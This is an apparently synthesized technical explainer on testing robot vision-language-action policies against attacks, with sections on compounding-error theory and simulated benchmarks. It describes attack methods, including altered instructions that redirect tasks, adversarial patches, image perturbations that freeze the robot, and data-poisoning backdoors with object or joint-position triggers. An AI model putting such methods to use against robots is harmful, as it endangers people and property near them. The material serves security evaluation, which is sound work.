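# Testing the security of robot control policies against multi-step attacks

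## Robot policies, attackers and the three meanings of a multi-step attack

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes into its next movements. Engineers can write one by hand or train a neural network on recorded examples of the job. The most general trained policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Security testers look for ways an attacker could make the robot fail or do a different job by tampering with the network's inputs or training data. Researchers do most of this work in simulation, where failures cause no physical damage.

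Robots differ from most targets of doctored inputs, such as image classifiers, because they act in a closed loop, where each action affects the next input. When a robot arm moves, the next camera image shows the arm's new position and whatever it pushed. A tester can therefore measure an attack's effect in two ways. A single-step test feeds the policy recorded images, with and without the attack, and measures how far the outputs differ. A closed-loop test lets the robot attempt the task under attack and checks where the objects end up. Closed-loop tests are slower and cost more, so it matters what they reveal that single-step tests do not.

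### One task through the loop

Suppose a robot arm over a table is given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The policy takes a camera image and the instruction as input and outputs an action. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers: three for small changes in position, three for small changes in rotation, and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA that most attack studies target, picks each number from 256 evenly spaced values, much as a language model picks its next word.

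Many policies output an action chunk instead, a short block of consecutive actions. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy runs again with the same instruction. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the loop as

$$s_{k+1} = F\big(s_k,\ U_m(\Pi(\tau, g(s_k)))\big)$$

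Here $s_k$ is the state of the robot and the table at the $k$-th query, $g(s_k)$ is the camera image of that state, $\tau$ is the instruction and $\Pi$ is the policy. $U_m$ keeps the first $m$ actions of the chunk, and $F$ gives the physical result of carrying them out. The instruction has no index because the policy receives the same text at every query. The state appears on both sides of the equation because each state depends partly on what the policy did in the previous one.

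To put a bowl on a plate, a robot has to reach for the bowl, then grasp, lift, carry, align and release it. If the gripper closes slightly off-centre, the next image shows a tilted bowl, and the policy has to continue from there. A rollout, or episode, is one complete run from the starting state to either success or a step limit.

Within a chunk of actions, a policy runs open-loop, meaning that it doesn't use new images to correct its motion until the chunk ends. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) ran four learned policies on a cheap real arm, and they executed between 24 and 100 steps before querying the network again. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at 30 frames a second, so 100 steps is more than three seconds of motion without visual correction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), treats this lack of feedback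 as an opening for attackers in its own right.

### How a VLA differs from a conventional robot program

A conventional robot program splits the job up. A perception module estimates where the bowl is, a planner computes a path, and a controller follows it. The modules pass each other values that an engineer can interpret, so if the estimated position of the bowl is wrong, the engineer can print it and see the error.

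A VLA has parts too (an image encoder, a language model in the middle, and a decoder that produces actions), but they exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. Training is mostly by imitation. An algorithm adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the action that a human demonstrator took, given the same image and instruction. The code contains no explicit definition of an object such as a bowl. Developers accept this because older rule-based robots worked only in controlled settings and needed extensive reprogramming for each new task, whereas VLAs cope to some degree with objects and phrasings that were absent from their training. However, any part of the image and any letter of the instruction can affect any joint of the arm. The VLA also inherits the language model's known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to odd strings of text.

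### What the simulator supplies

A simulator has to compute the physics, render the images that the policy receives, reset the scene to a chosen starting state after each run, and check whether the robot has done the task.

Most of the attack studies use *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark built on the robot manipulation simulator Robosuite and the MuJoCo physics engine. Each task has a file that lists the objects, their starting placement and the goal, which is a set of yes-or-no relations such as On(bowl, plate). The success predicate automatically checks whether all of these relations hold, and the run ends when they do. A policy's score is the share of runs that satisfy the predicate within the step limit.

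Exact resets make it easier to isolate the effect of an attack. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) first run the policy on the original instruction and store the result, then run it on the altered instruction and compare the two. On a real bench, a person puts the ball or bowl back by hand, never in quite the same place.

But the predicate checks only the state of the objects, not how they got there, so a robot that sweeps a mug off the table on its way to the plate still passes. Wu and colleagues therefore count collisions, joint-limit violations and excessive force separately.

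### What an attacker may touch, and what the attacker knows

Attack studies start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Results from different threat models are hard to compare, but headline percentages often appear without the threat model they depend on.

The narrowest access is to the instruction alone. Puthumanaillam and colleagues let the attacker alter only the text, once, before the run begins, and the altered text must still read as the user's command. Other attackers can change what the camera sees, either by altering the image itself or, with less access, by placing something in the scene. In *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes the image's pixels by amounts too small to notice easily, which in practice requires getting into the robot's software. An attacker can instead print an adversarial patch,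 a small image region optimised to change the policy's actions, and leave it in the scene. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) allows one static patch and rules out changing the model, commanding the arm or touching its controller.

An attacker who reaches the training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an ordinary object on the table, and Li and colleagues' survey describes one backdoor triggered by the starting position of the robot's joints. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the policy behaves normally without the trigger. Unlike patches, backdoors can fade when users later fine-tune the model on clean data. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports that this happens quickly with earlier attacks.

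A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute which change to the input affects the output most. A black-box attacker can only try inputs and observe the outputs. FreezeVLA assumes white-box access to the model but no control over the user's instruction. SABER's attacker is black-box and learns only from finished rollouts. Many studies fall between these categories, and their labels can be misleading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that one patch attack advertised as "model-agnostic" still needs the internal outputs of the victim's image encoder.

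What an attacker knows while preparing an attack can differ from what it knows while carrying it out. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attacker delivers a single sentence and then does nothing, but beforehand it may test candidate sentences on the same policy in the same scene. That is a strong assumption for an attack on a locked-down product, as they acknowledge in their limitations.

### What counts as success for the attacker

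An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way, for example if the bowl ends up on the floor or the arm never moves. A targeted attack, or task redirection, succeeds only if the robot completes a different task that the attacker chose, such as putting the bowl on the stove. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a strict version of this criterion, in which the final state must satisfy the attacker's goal and fail the user's.

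In this literature, a "targeted" attack may aim for a particular output value rather than a particular robot behaviour. The "Targeted Manipulation Attack" in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) pushes chosen numbers in the action towards zero. The paper scores the attack by how often the task fails, so at the level of the task it is untargeted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, re-ran a range of published attacks and concluded that all of them caused either unspecific failure or a frozen robot. Their own backdoor made the robot carry out a chosen sequence of actions in 58.4% of simulated trials on average, with 4% of the training examples poisoned.

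### Three things that "multi-step" can mean

Authors use "multi-step", "long-horizon" and "trajectory-level" for at least three different things, and a result about one says little about the others.

**One fixed disturbance that acts through many steps.** The attacker makes one change, such as placing a patch on the table or altering the instruction, and that change is in the policy's input at every query. In the partial-observation study, the attacker by default tunes the patch on the first 40 frames of a run and then leaves it in place, while the longest tasks run for up to 520 steps.

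A multi-step attack can be **a sequence of interventions planned over time**, where the attacker keeps acting and can respond to what has happened. *STA* (2026), a study of driving policies, trains an attacker that receives the sensor data, the action the car would have taken and the number of attacks it has left. At each moment, the attacker decides whether to attack and which sensor to disturb. In *CIVA* (2026), the attacker chooses a new small change for every video frame to lower the victim's total reward over the episode. The paper notes that optimising each frame separately makes it hard to build up a cumulative effect.

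**A multi-step attack can mean one whose intended outcome has several stages.** The robot must approach, grasp, carry and release an object in the right order, but for the attacker's goal. Most ways of disturbing a robot do not produce such a sequence.

An attack can be multi-step in one of these senses and not in another. The altered instruction of Puthumanaillam and colleagues is a fixed disturbance with a multi-stage outcome, and so is the AttackVLA backdoor. *CIVA* plans over time, but its only goal is to make the victim perform badly. SABER is also a single disturbance acting through many steps, because the robot receives one fixed sentence. SABER calls its attacker "multi-turn" because a language model edits the instruction in rounds before the run, choosing where and how to change it.

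### A long task is not the same as a closed-loop test

Task length also does not determine the type of test. A tester can run a short task, such as picking up one bowl, in closed loop from start to finish, or score an attack on single frames from a long task.

FreezeVLA does the latter. It took images from LIBERO's recorded data, including LIBERO-10, the suite of ten longer tasks, and measured how often a doctored image made the model output its "stop" signal. On LIBERO-10 the attack reached 92.2% against OpenVLA, but this rate is for individual images from long tasks, and no long task was run. FreezeVLA argues that a single frame might be enough because a frozen robot keeps its viewpoint, so the next image will look much like the last. That is reasonable for freezing, but it would not carry over to an attack that makes the arm move, since the arm's motion changes the image the attack depends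 on. AttackVLA's comparison table nevertheless lists the same 92.2% under the same heading as whole-task failure rates for other attacks.

### What recorded images leave out

In Wang and colleagues' 2024 patch experiments, the patch that caused larger output errors did not always make the robot fail more often. They measured output error as the distance between the policy's output and the correct action, as a share of the largest possible error. Two of their patches attacked the three position values. The one designed to change the arm's direction of travel caused an output error of 14.5% and a failure rate of 89.7%, compared with 11.4% and 99.5% for a standard attack borrowed from image classification. This is only one pair of patches, one of the failure rates was already close to 100%, and a third patch scored highest on both measures.

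Cowling's experiments, which involve no attacker, show a simpler reason for the gap. The policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 real runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest pose. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot detect this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Scoring the policies over chunks of different length explains part of this odd ranking, but two VLAs trained on 200 demonstrations can be compared directly. Their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Counting only runs in which the arm started, the rates were 71% and 73%.

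However, there is decent evidence that single-step scores help show which policy is better. *VRBench* (2026) scored six models offline and found the same ranking as in closed-loop runs. For one of the models, the closed-loop runs used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that across 50 trained policies, lower error on recorded actions generally went with higher success, though not reliably enough to replace rollouts.

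All of that concerns policies that nobody is attacking, and an attack makes the recordings less relevant. Puthumanaillam and colleagues explain that the recordings come from the ordinary run, while an attack's success depends on the states it causes. Suppose an altered instruction turns the first reach a little towards the stove. A second later, the camera captures an image that did not occur in the ordinary run. The policy may recover and put the bowl on the plate, or it may drift further off, and the recording cannot be used to tell which.

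## How a small error grows over a task

Whether the arm recovers or drifts further depends on how much error the policy adds at each query and on whether the existing error shrinks or grows. A bowl held slightly off-centre may settle as the gripper closes, or it may tip a little more with every movement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues combine both effects in one inequality, which also shows what a tester has to measure.

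### A bound on the drift

Start two runs from the same state. In one, the policy receives the altered instruction and passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ In the other, a reference policy passes through $s^\star_0, s^\star_1, s^\star_2, \dots$ Write $u(s)$ for the actions that the attacked policy executes from state $s$ before its next query, and $u^\star(s)$ for the actions that the reference policy would execute from that state. Then define

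$$\epsilon_k = \|u(s_k) - u^\star(s_k)\|, \qquad \delta_k = \|s_k - s^\star_k\|$$

The action error $\epsilon_k$ measures how much the two policies' actions differ in a single state, the one the attacked run has reached at query $k$. The deviation $\delta_k$ is the distance between the two runs.

The derivation assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results, both for the physics $F$ and for the reference policy:

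$$\|F(s,u) - F(s',u')\| \le L_s\|s-s'\| + L_u\|u-u'\|, \qquad \|u^\star(s) - u^\star(s')\| \le L_\star\|s-s'\|$$

$L_s$ limits how much a gap between two states can widen in one step if the robot does the same thing in both. $L_u$ limits how far a difference in actions can push the states apart. $L_\star$ limits how sharply the reference policy changes its actions when the state changes. Applied to the two runs, the physics inequality gives

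$$\delta_{k+1} \le L_s\,\delta_k + L_u\,\|u(s_k) - u^\star(s^\star_k)\|$$

The last term compares different policies in different states. To split it, add and subtract $u^\star(s_k)$, which is what the reference policy would do in the attacked run's state. The gap between the policies in that state is $\epsilon_k$, and the reference policy's own change between the two states is at most $L_\star\delta_k$. So

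$$\delta_{k+1} \le \alpha\,\delta_k + L_u\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \alpha = L_s + L_u L_\star$$

The runs start together, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Substituting step by step gives $\delta_1 \le L_u\epsilon_0$, then $\delta_2 \le \alpha L_u\epsilon_0 + L_u\epsilon_1$, and after $K$ queries

$$\delta_K \le L_u\left(\alpha^{K-1}\epsilon_0 + \alpha^{K-2}\epsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \epsilon_{K-1}\right)$$

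Each error enters once, scaled by $L_u$, and its contribution then grows or shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ at every remaining query. The errors must come from the states $s_k$, which depend on earlier errors and do not appear in recordings of an ordinary run.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a reference policy that reaches the attacker's target, so a small bound is good for the attacker. If the reference run leaves the bowl inside the plate by a margin larger than the bound, the attacked run must also end with the bowl on the plate. The algebra does not depend on where the reference policy leads, so if the reference is the unattacked policy, the same sum limits how far an attack can push the robot off its normal course.

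### Twenty queries with the same small error

The table shows how the bound depends on when the error occurs for three values of $\alpha$, with $L_u = 1$, $K = 20$ and an action error of 0.01.

| | Error at every query | Error at the first query only | Error at the last query only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.088 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $\alpha = 1.1$ | 0.57 | 0.061 | 0.01 |

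With an error at every query, raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the bound more than sixfold. Doubling the task to 40 queries raises the bound to about 4.4 for $\alpha = 1.1$ but only to 0.099 for $\alpha = 0.9$, where it can't exceed 0.1 however long the task is.

The other two columns show why timing matters. An error at the first query is multiplied by $\alpha$ 19 more times, while an error at the last query isn't multiplied again. The early error therefore adds about six times as much to the bound as the late one when $\alpha = 1.1$, and about a seventh as much when $\alpha = 0.9$. If the bound is a fair guide to the real drift, an attacker who can interfere only once would do best to attack early in the first case and late in the second. A single-step test measures the same error of 0.01 at the attacked query in all of these cases.

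### What the bound leaves out

The sum is an upper limit, and the real deviation can be far smaller, partly because the derivation ignores the direction of the reference policy's corrections. Suppose a gripper moves exactly as commanded, so that $s_{k+1} = s_k + u_k$, and the reference policy always closes half of the remaining distance to its goal. Any deviation then halves at each step. But $L_s = 1$, $L_u = 1$ and $L_\star = 0.5$, so $\alpha = 1.5$, and the bound grows by half at each step. The formula gives $\alpha < 1$ only if the physics alone shrinks differences between states.

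Contact causes the opposite problem. A gripper that closes one millimetre off-centre may hold the bowl, and one that closes slightly further off may let it slip. A tiny difference in state then leads to a large difference in outcome, which no reasonable value of $L_s$ can bound. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and claim the bound only for regions where the motion is smooth. They make the same reservation for policies like OpenVLA that pick from a fixed list of values, because a small change in the image can change which value they pick. They also point out that attacks can succeed when the conditions of the proof fail. So the bound explains why a tester has to run the task, but it predicts the result poorly.

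### States the demonstrations never covered

Errors grow this way even without an attacker, an effect roboticists call compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account. A policy trained by imitation learns only from states that the expert visited. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

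Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the task takes $T$ steps. The chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, and after the first mistake the policy may get every remaining step wrong. The average number of mistakes is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. Two of the three researchers had already proved this limit. With one wrong action per thousand and a task of 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Some problems reach this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the limit without further assumptions.

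Ross and colleagues also prove a milder result for policies whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states they reach themselves. The extra cost of the whole run is at most $vT\epsilon$, where $v$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $v$ stays small and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. If the expert can't undo the mistake, as when a glass breaks, $v$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

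They propose an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to get a low error rate in those states:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The method also needs an expert who can say how to recover from situations a competent person would not get into. Attackers can use the same loop, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues adapt it to search for altered instructions.

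### Continuous actions

Ross and colleagues count wrong actions, which makes sense when the action is a choice such as left or right. But a robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, and a learned policy almost never reproduces them exactly. By this count, the policy is wrong at almost every step, even if each error is tiny, and the limit is no longer useful.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors in continuous actions can be much worse than the quadratic formula suggests. They construct control problems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. For any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the error during execution on at least one of these problems grows as $1.05^H$ times the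 error achievable on the expert's data, where $H$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

In a simplified example from the paper, the deviation follows $x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t$, where $\rho$ is slightly above 1 and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert stays at $x = 0$, so the demonstrations don't reveal the sign. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves like $u = cx$ for some $c$, and the deviation is multiplied at each step by $c + \rho$ or $c - \rho$, depending on the sign. If $\rho = 1.1$, choosing $c = -1.1$ cancels the deviation when the sign is positive but more than doubles it at every step when the sign is negative. No choice of $c$ keeps both factors below 1.1 in size.

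In this example the system drifts even without a policy. The full proof uses a two-dimensional version in which doing nothing would be safe, but a learner that matches the expert's actions cannot do nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself may be unstable, the error can grow as $2^H$, again up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the milder one can be avoided. The proof does not cover policies that remember earlier states, change abruptly, or add randomness that depends on the state. Demonstrations that cover enough different states also prevent the error growth. In simulations of the hard system, action chunks avoided exponential growth, and plain imitation did worse than diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess. With plain imitation, error on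 held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while the policy performed increasingly badly when run, so a tester who looked only at recorded data would have thought it was improving.

### Measuring growth one state at a time

The theory does not establish how often errors grow on ordinary robot tasks. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this in simulation on twelve manipulation tasks, including lifting a cube, hanging a tool and opening a kitchen drawer. Goyal added a small random error to the movement part of one action, about as large as the policy's usual prediction error, and compared the run with an otherwise identical one without the error. In one version, the robot then replayed a fixed series of actions. In the other, the policy replanned at every step, using the same random draws in both runs so that only the added error could make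 them differ.

Goyal fitted a growth rate to the gap over the next 24 steps. Goyal called a state unstable if that rate would at least double the gap over that period, and stable if it would at least halve it, provided the direction was statistically clear. All other states went into a middle category.

Stable states were rare. With replanning, Goyal found 3 to 88 per task, among hundreds of other states. Without replanning, at most 5.5% of states were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable. Replanning often stopped clear growth in the gap but almost never turned it into clear shrinkage. Most states were neither stable nor unstable. In the tests without replanning, this was mainly because the gap changed little, and only rarely because the measurement was too noisy. The evidence that policies seldom correct a small error is therefore stronger than the evidence that errors usually grow rapidly.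 An error that persists without growing still matters if every query adds a new one, as the row for $\alpha = 1$ in the table shows.

The gap also widened quickly at first and then levelled off, so when Goyal fitted the same runs over 8 steps instead of 24, the unstable share without replanning rose to between 40% and 85%. For action chunks that the diffusion policies planned themselves, the median growth over 8 steps corresponds to a factor of 1.05 to 1.12 per step, depending on the task. For recorded actions on the same tasks, the median growth over 24 steps corresponds to a factor of only 1.01 to 1.03 per step. An $\alpha$ of 1.1 is therefore plausible for the first few steps after an error, but it greatly overstates the drift over twenty steps.

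The errors in Goyal's study were random and came one at a time. An attacker can choose the direction of the error, and a patch or an altered instruction acts at every query, so these rates probably understate what an attack can do.

### How much ordinary failure comes from compounding

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to blame every failed run on compounding error. Policies trained on human demonstrations often do better if they execute several actions before looking again. A common explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to build up. If that were right, frequent replanning should become the better choice once measures against compounding error are in place. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulated task where the robot screws a leg into a table top.

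When trained on 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that used only what the policy could observe, the policy did best executing four actions at a time, which fits the explanation that small errors compound. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 only slightly shifted how many actions it was best to execute at a time. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections from the scripted expert, made little difference for that expert and no noticeable difference for a second scripted expert whose actions depended on the past.

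That dependence on the past had a much larger effect. Human demonstrators pause, hesitate and realign, and a policy that receives only the last two images has no information about how long it has been pausing. Some robots hovered over the table leg and repeated the same approach until time ran out. When the researchers used an expert without hidden memory, replanning after every action worked best on all four simulated tasks they tried.

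Some of the missing stability in Goyal's result may come from the closed-loop test, which made the policies replan at every step. Many of them had learned from human demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues found that such policies do badly in that setting. In an attack test, a robot that hovers until the step limit may not have suffered a growing error, so testers need a run without the attack to see whether it would have hovered anyway.

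### A policy that looked robust on fixed inputs

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, compared the two kinds of test directly. The policies received the object's position as numbers instead of an image. Malili trained them on 200 human demonstrations per task, with random noise of 0, 6, 12 or 24 millimetres added to that position. Such training is meant to teach the policy not to rely too much on a noisy reading.

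Training with noise seemed to work when policies were tested on fixed recorded states. Malili shifted the position reading by 5 millimetres and measured how much the action changed, relative to a policy trained without noise. For diffusion policies on a can-picking task, the change fell to 53% with 6 millimetres of training noise, about 25% with 12 and 9% with 24. The policy trained with the most noise would therefore look the most robust in a single-step test.

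With perfect position readings, the four policies succeeded in 100%, 88%, 65% and 22% of full runs, in order of increasing training noise. When the readings were noisy, the policies trained with noise still did worse on average than the one trained without it.

Malili then added a constant 10-millimetre error to the policies' reading and measured how far the gripper's aim moved. Fifteen policies, across two tasks and two types of network, met the conditions for this test. The aim of all fifteen moved more than expected from the recorded states, and in eight it moved by almost the full 10 millimetres.

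This happens because the policy learns to use the arm's position as a clue to where the can is. The clue is reliable in demonstrations, where a person steers the arm towards the real can. But when the policy controls the arm and misjudges the can's location, it moves the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seems to confirm the error. A patch that consistently shifted where a policy locates an object could plausibly have the same effect, although Malili tested neither images nor an attacker.

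Malili also predicted in advance the success rates on the can task for two new noise levels, using the response on fixed states and a curve fitted to the earlier policies. The predicted rates were 76% and 40%, and the measured rates were 76% and 38%, over 120 runs each. So a single-step measurement can predict success in full runs once someone has calibrated it on such runs, but here a lower response meant a worse policy. The training noise alone predicted the results equally well, so low sensitivity may not be the cause of the failures. For a simpler type of network, the link between sensitivity and success was weak, and on the other task, fitting a nut over a peg, training with noise helped those networks cope with noisy readings.

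## The simulated benchmarks for language-conditioned manipulation

Malili's policies depended on a cue that was reliable only in the demonstrations. The usual benchmarks make such shortcuts hard to notice because their test scenes are almost the same as their training scenes. This matters most for LIBERO, which most attack studies use.

### LIBERO

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO in 2023 to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should build on the old ones without forgetting them. They created its 130 tasks for a simulated arm from sentence templates in Ego4D, a large collection of videos of daily activities. Most researchers now skip the lifelong part and instead train a policy on all the tasks of one or more suites at once, then report its success rate.

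The standard evaluation uses four suites of ten tasks:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its location.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different item in a basket in each task.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their positions stay the same and the job changes, for example from turning on the stove to putting the wine bottle on the rack.
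- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. Going by the task list in *SPA* (2024), nine of them join two sub-tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The exception is putting a book in a desk caddy.

The other 90 tasks are short, and Liu and colleagues meant them mainly as training data.

People recorded 50 demonstrations per task by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. For testing, each task has 50 saved starting states, so a full evaluation of the four suites takes 2,000 runs. These starting states differ very little. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting states. In the other four tasks, its position varies by at most 1.9 centimetres. All of these positions are within 5 millimetres of where the object was at the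 start of a demonstration.

In the task file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the bowl starts somewhere in a 5-centimetre square. The goal is for the drawer to be open and the bowl to be inside it.

The simulator runs at 20 steps per second. Liu and colleagues capped every run at 600 steps, but later studies set their own limits. *ELMO* (2026), a study of action chunking, allows 280 steps for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. *PREM* (2026) allows 220 for Spatial, while *MiniWAM* (2026) allows 700 for Long and 400 for the rest. An attack that only slows the robot down could therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

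### Both moka pots on the stove

One of the Long tasks has the instruction "put both moka pots on the stove". The arm holds still for ten steps while the objects settle, and then the policy receives its first image. The robot has to reach for one pot, grasp it, carry it to the stove and let go, then do the same with the other pot, finding room for it next to the first. *WorldFailBench* (2026) notes that all parts of a LIBERO-Long goal must hold at the same time, so if the robot knocks the first pot off while placing the second, it has to put the first one back. The limit is 520 steps, or 26 seconds.

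In *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection, OpenVLA's runs of this task lasted 410 steps on average, or about 20.5 seconds, and 16 of 50 succeeded. The average includes the failures, so it isn't the time a clean run takes. The same study ran π0-FAST, a variant of the VLA π0 from the company Physical Intelligence. Its runs averaged 378 steps, and one of 50 succeeded. (Since nearly all of them failed, the study must have cut them off well before step 520.)

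The two policies also differ in how often they receive a new image. OpenVLA received one at every step, so an average run took about 410 queries, while π0-FAST executed five steps per query and needed about 74. Errors can build up at every query, so a task's length in seconds is a poor measure of how many opportunities an attack has unless the tester also reports how many steps the policy executes per query.

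### Chains of instructions in CALVIN

*CALVIN* (2021) tests longer sequences by giving the robot a new instruction whenever it finishes the previous one. A chain might begin with opening a drawer, picking up a blue block, and pushing the block into the drawer. The benchmark has 34 tasks and four versions of the table, A to D. In the most common test, which *PAIR* (2026) also uses, a policy trains on A, B and C and then attempts 1,000 chains of five instructions on D.

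The score is the average number of instructions completed in a row. If $q_k$ is the share of chains in which the robot completes at least the first $k$ instructions, then

$$\bar{L} = q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5$$

A chain that breaks after three instructions counts towards $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and so adds three to the total before averaging. Suppose every instruction succeeds with the same probability $p$, regardless of what came before. Then $q_k = p^k$:

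| Success per instruction | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% | 4.30 |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% | 2.69 |

An attack that lowers success per instruction from 95% to 80% looks modest on single tasks, but it more than halves the share of chains the policy completes.

Real instructions are not independent, since each one starts from whatever the last one left behind, but the formula is still useful for reading published scores. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a best result of 4.78 for the A, B, C to D test, or about 98.5% per instruction. The paper also tests how much such scores depend on the layout. CALVIN's test fixes the blocks in the same poses every time, although they vary during training. With new poses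 drawn from the training range, the average length for X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, fell from 4.17 to 3.14, or from roughly 94% to 85% per instruction.

CALVIN suits some attack questions better than LIBERO because a CALVIN policy receives up to five instructions in a run instead of one, so an attacker who controls the text could act at several points. But CALVIN's score doesn't include what else the robot touched. It also stops counting at the first failure, so it can't show whether an attacked robot would have managed the later instructions.

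### SimplerEnv, RLBench and RoboCasa

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SimplerEnv, which tests policies trained on recordings of real robots, whereas most simulated benchmarks supply their own training data. It simulates two real set-ups, Google's RT-1 robot and the small WidowX arm from the Bridge dataset. A tester can therefore attack the same network that would drive a physical arm, although the simulated scores may not closely match physical ones.

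SimplerEnv records the success rate, which on the WidowX tasks is based on only 96 runs. Changing one setting can also change the rate greatly. Ide and colleagues ran X-VLA on these tasks and got 0% when it executed five steps per query and 94% when it executed thirty. A high score doesn't prove that a policy has transferred anything from real data, either. Jiang and colleagues trained one tiny policy per task on scripted demonstrations from the simulator itself, and together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 runs, compared with a reported 92 for X-VLA.

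RLBench dates from 2019 and has 100 tasks, with demonstrations from a motion planner instead of a person. It also scores only whether the robot succeeds, not the path it takes. It is used less in current VLA research, and Jiang and colleagues left it out of their audit because five other benchmarks appear far more often.

RoboCasa generates kitchens with varied layouts and objects, which makes shortcuts harder. Its score is also the share of runs that end in success. Jiang and colleagues built a small test policy that receives no text, and it scored 18.8% on RoboCasa, compared with the best published result of 79.2%.

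### Newer benchmarks with longer tasks

Researchers studying long tasks in 2026 still use CALVIN but increasingly add tests that require memory. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) pairs CALVIN with MIKASA-Robo, whose tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. *Beyond Short-Horizon* (2026) introduces RuleSafe, whose tasks have several stages and in which the current image alone doesn't determine the right action. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) tests memory in robots that also drive around, and cites BEHAVIOR-1K, a related benchmark of 1,000 household activities.

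Two broader benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, are also widely used. RoboTwin 2.0 is for robots with two arms. According to *CogACT2* (2026), it has 50 tasks, including stacking and handing objects over, and RoboDojo has 42, with separate groups for long tasks and for memory. *WAMotor* (2026) runs each RoboTwin 2.0 task 100 times in clean scenes and 100 times with random clutter, lighting and table heights. The best reported scores on RoboTwin 2.0 had reached 96% by June 2026.

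All of these benchmarks record whether the robot finished the task, and the memory tests also show something about whether it kept track of earlier events. These measures don't cover damage along the way. The hardest benchmarks are also less suited to attack tests because policies score low on them. If a policy completes 20 of 100 runs without an attack, an attacker can make at most 20 more fail. Policies have high success rates on LIBERO, which is a practical reason to keep using it.

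### What a success check leaves out

Because LIBERO's success predicate doesn't depend on the robot's path, a robot could pick up the wrong object, drop it, hit the stove on the way and still pass the moka pot task. The run also ends as soon as the goal holds, so the score doesn't measure whether the pots stay on the stove.

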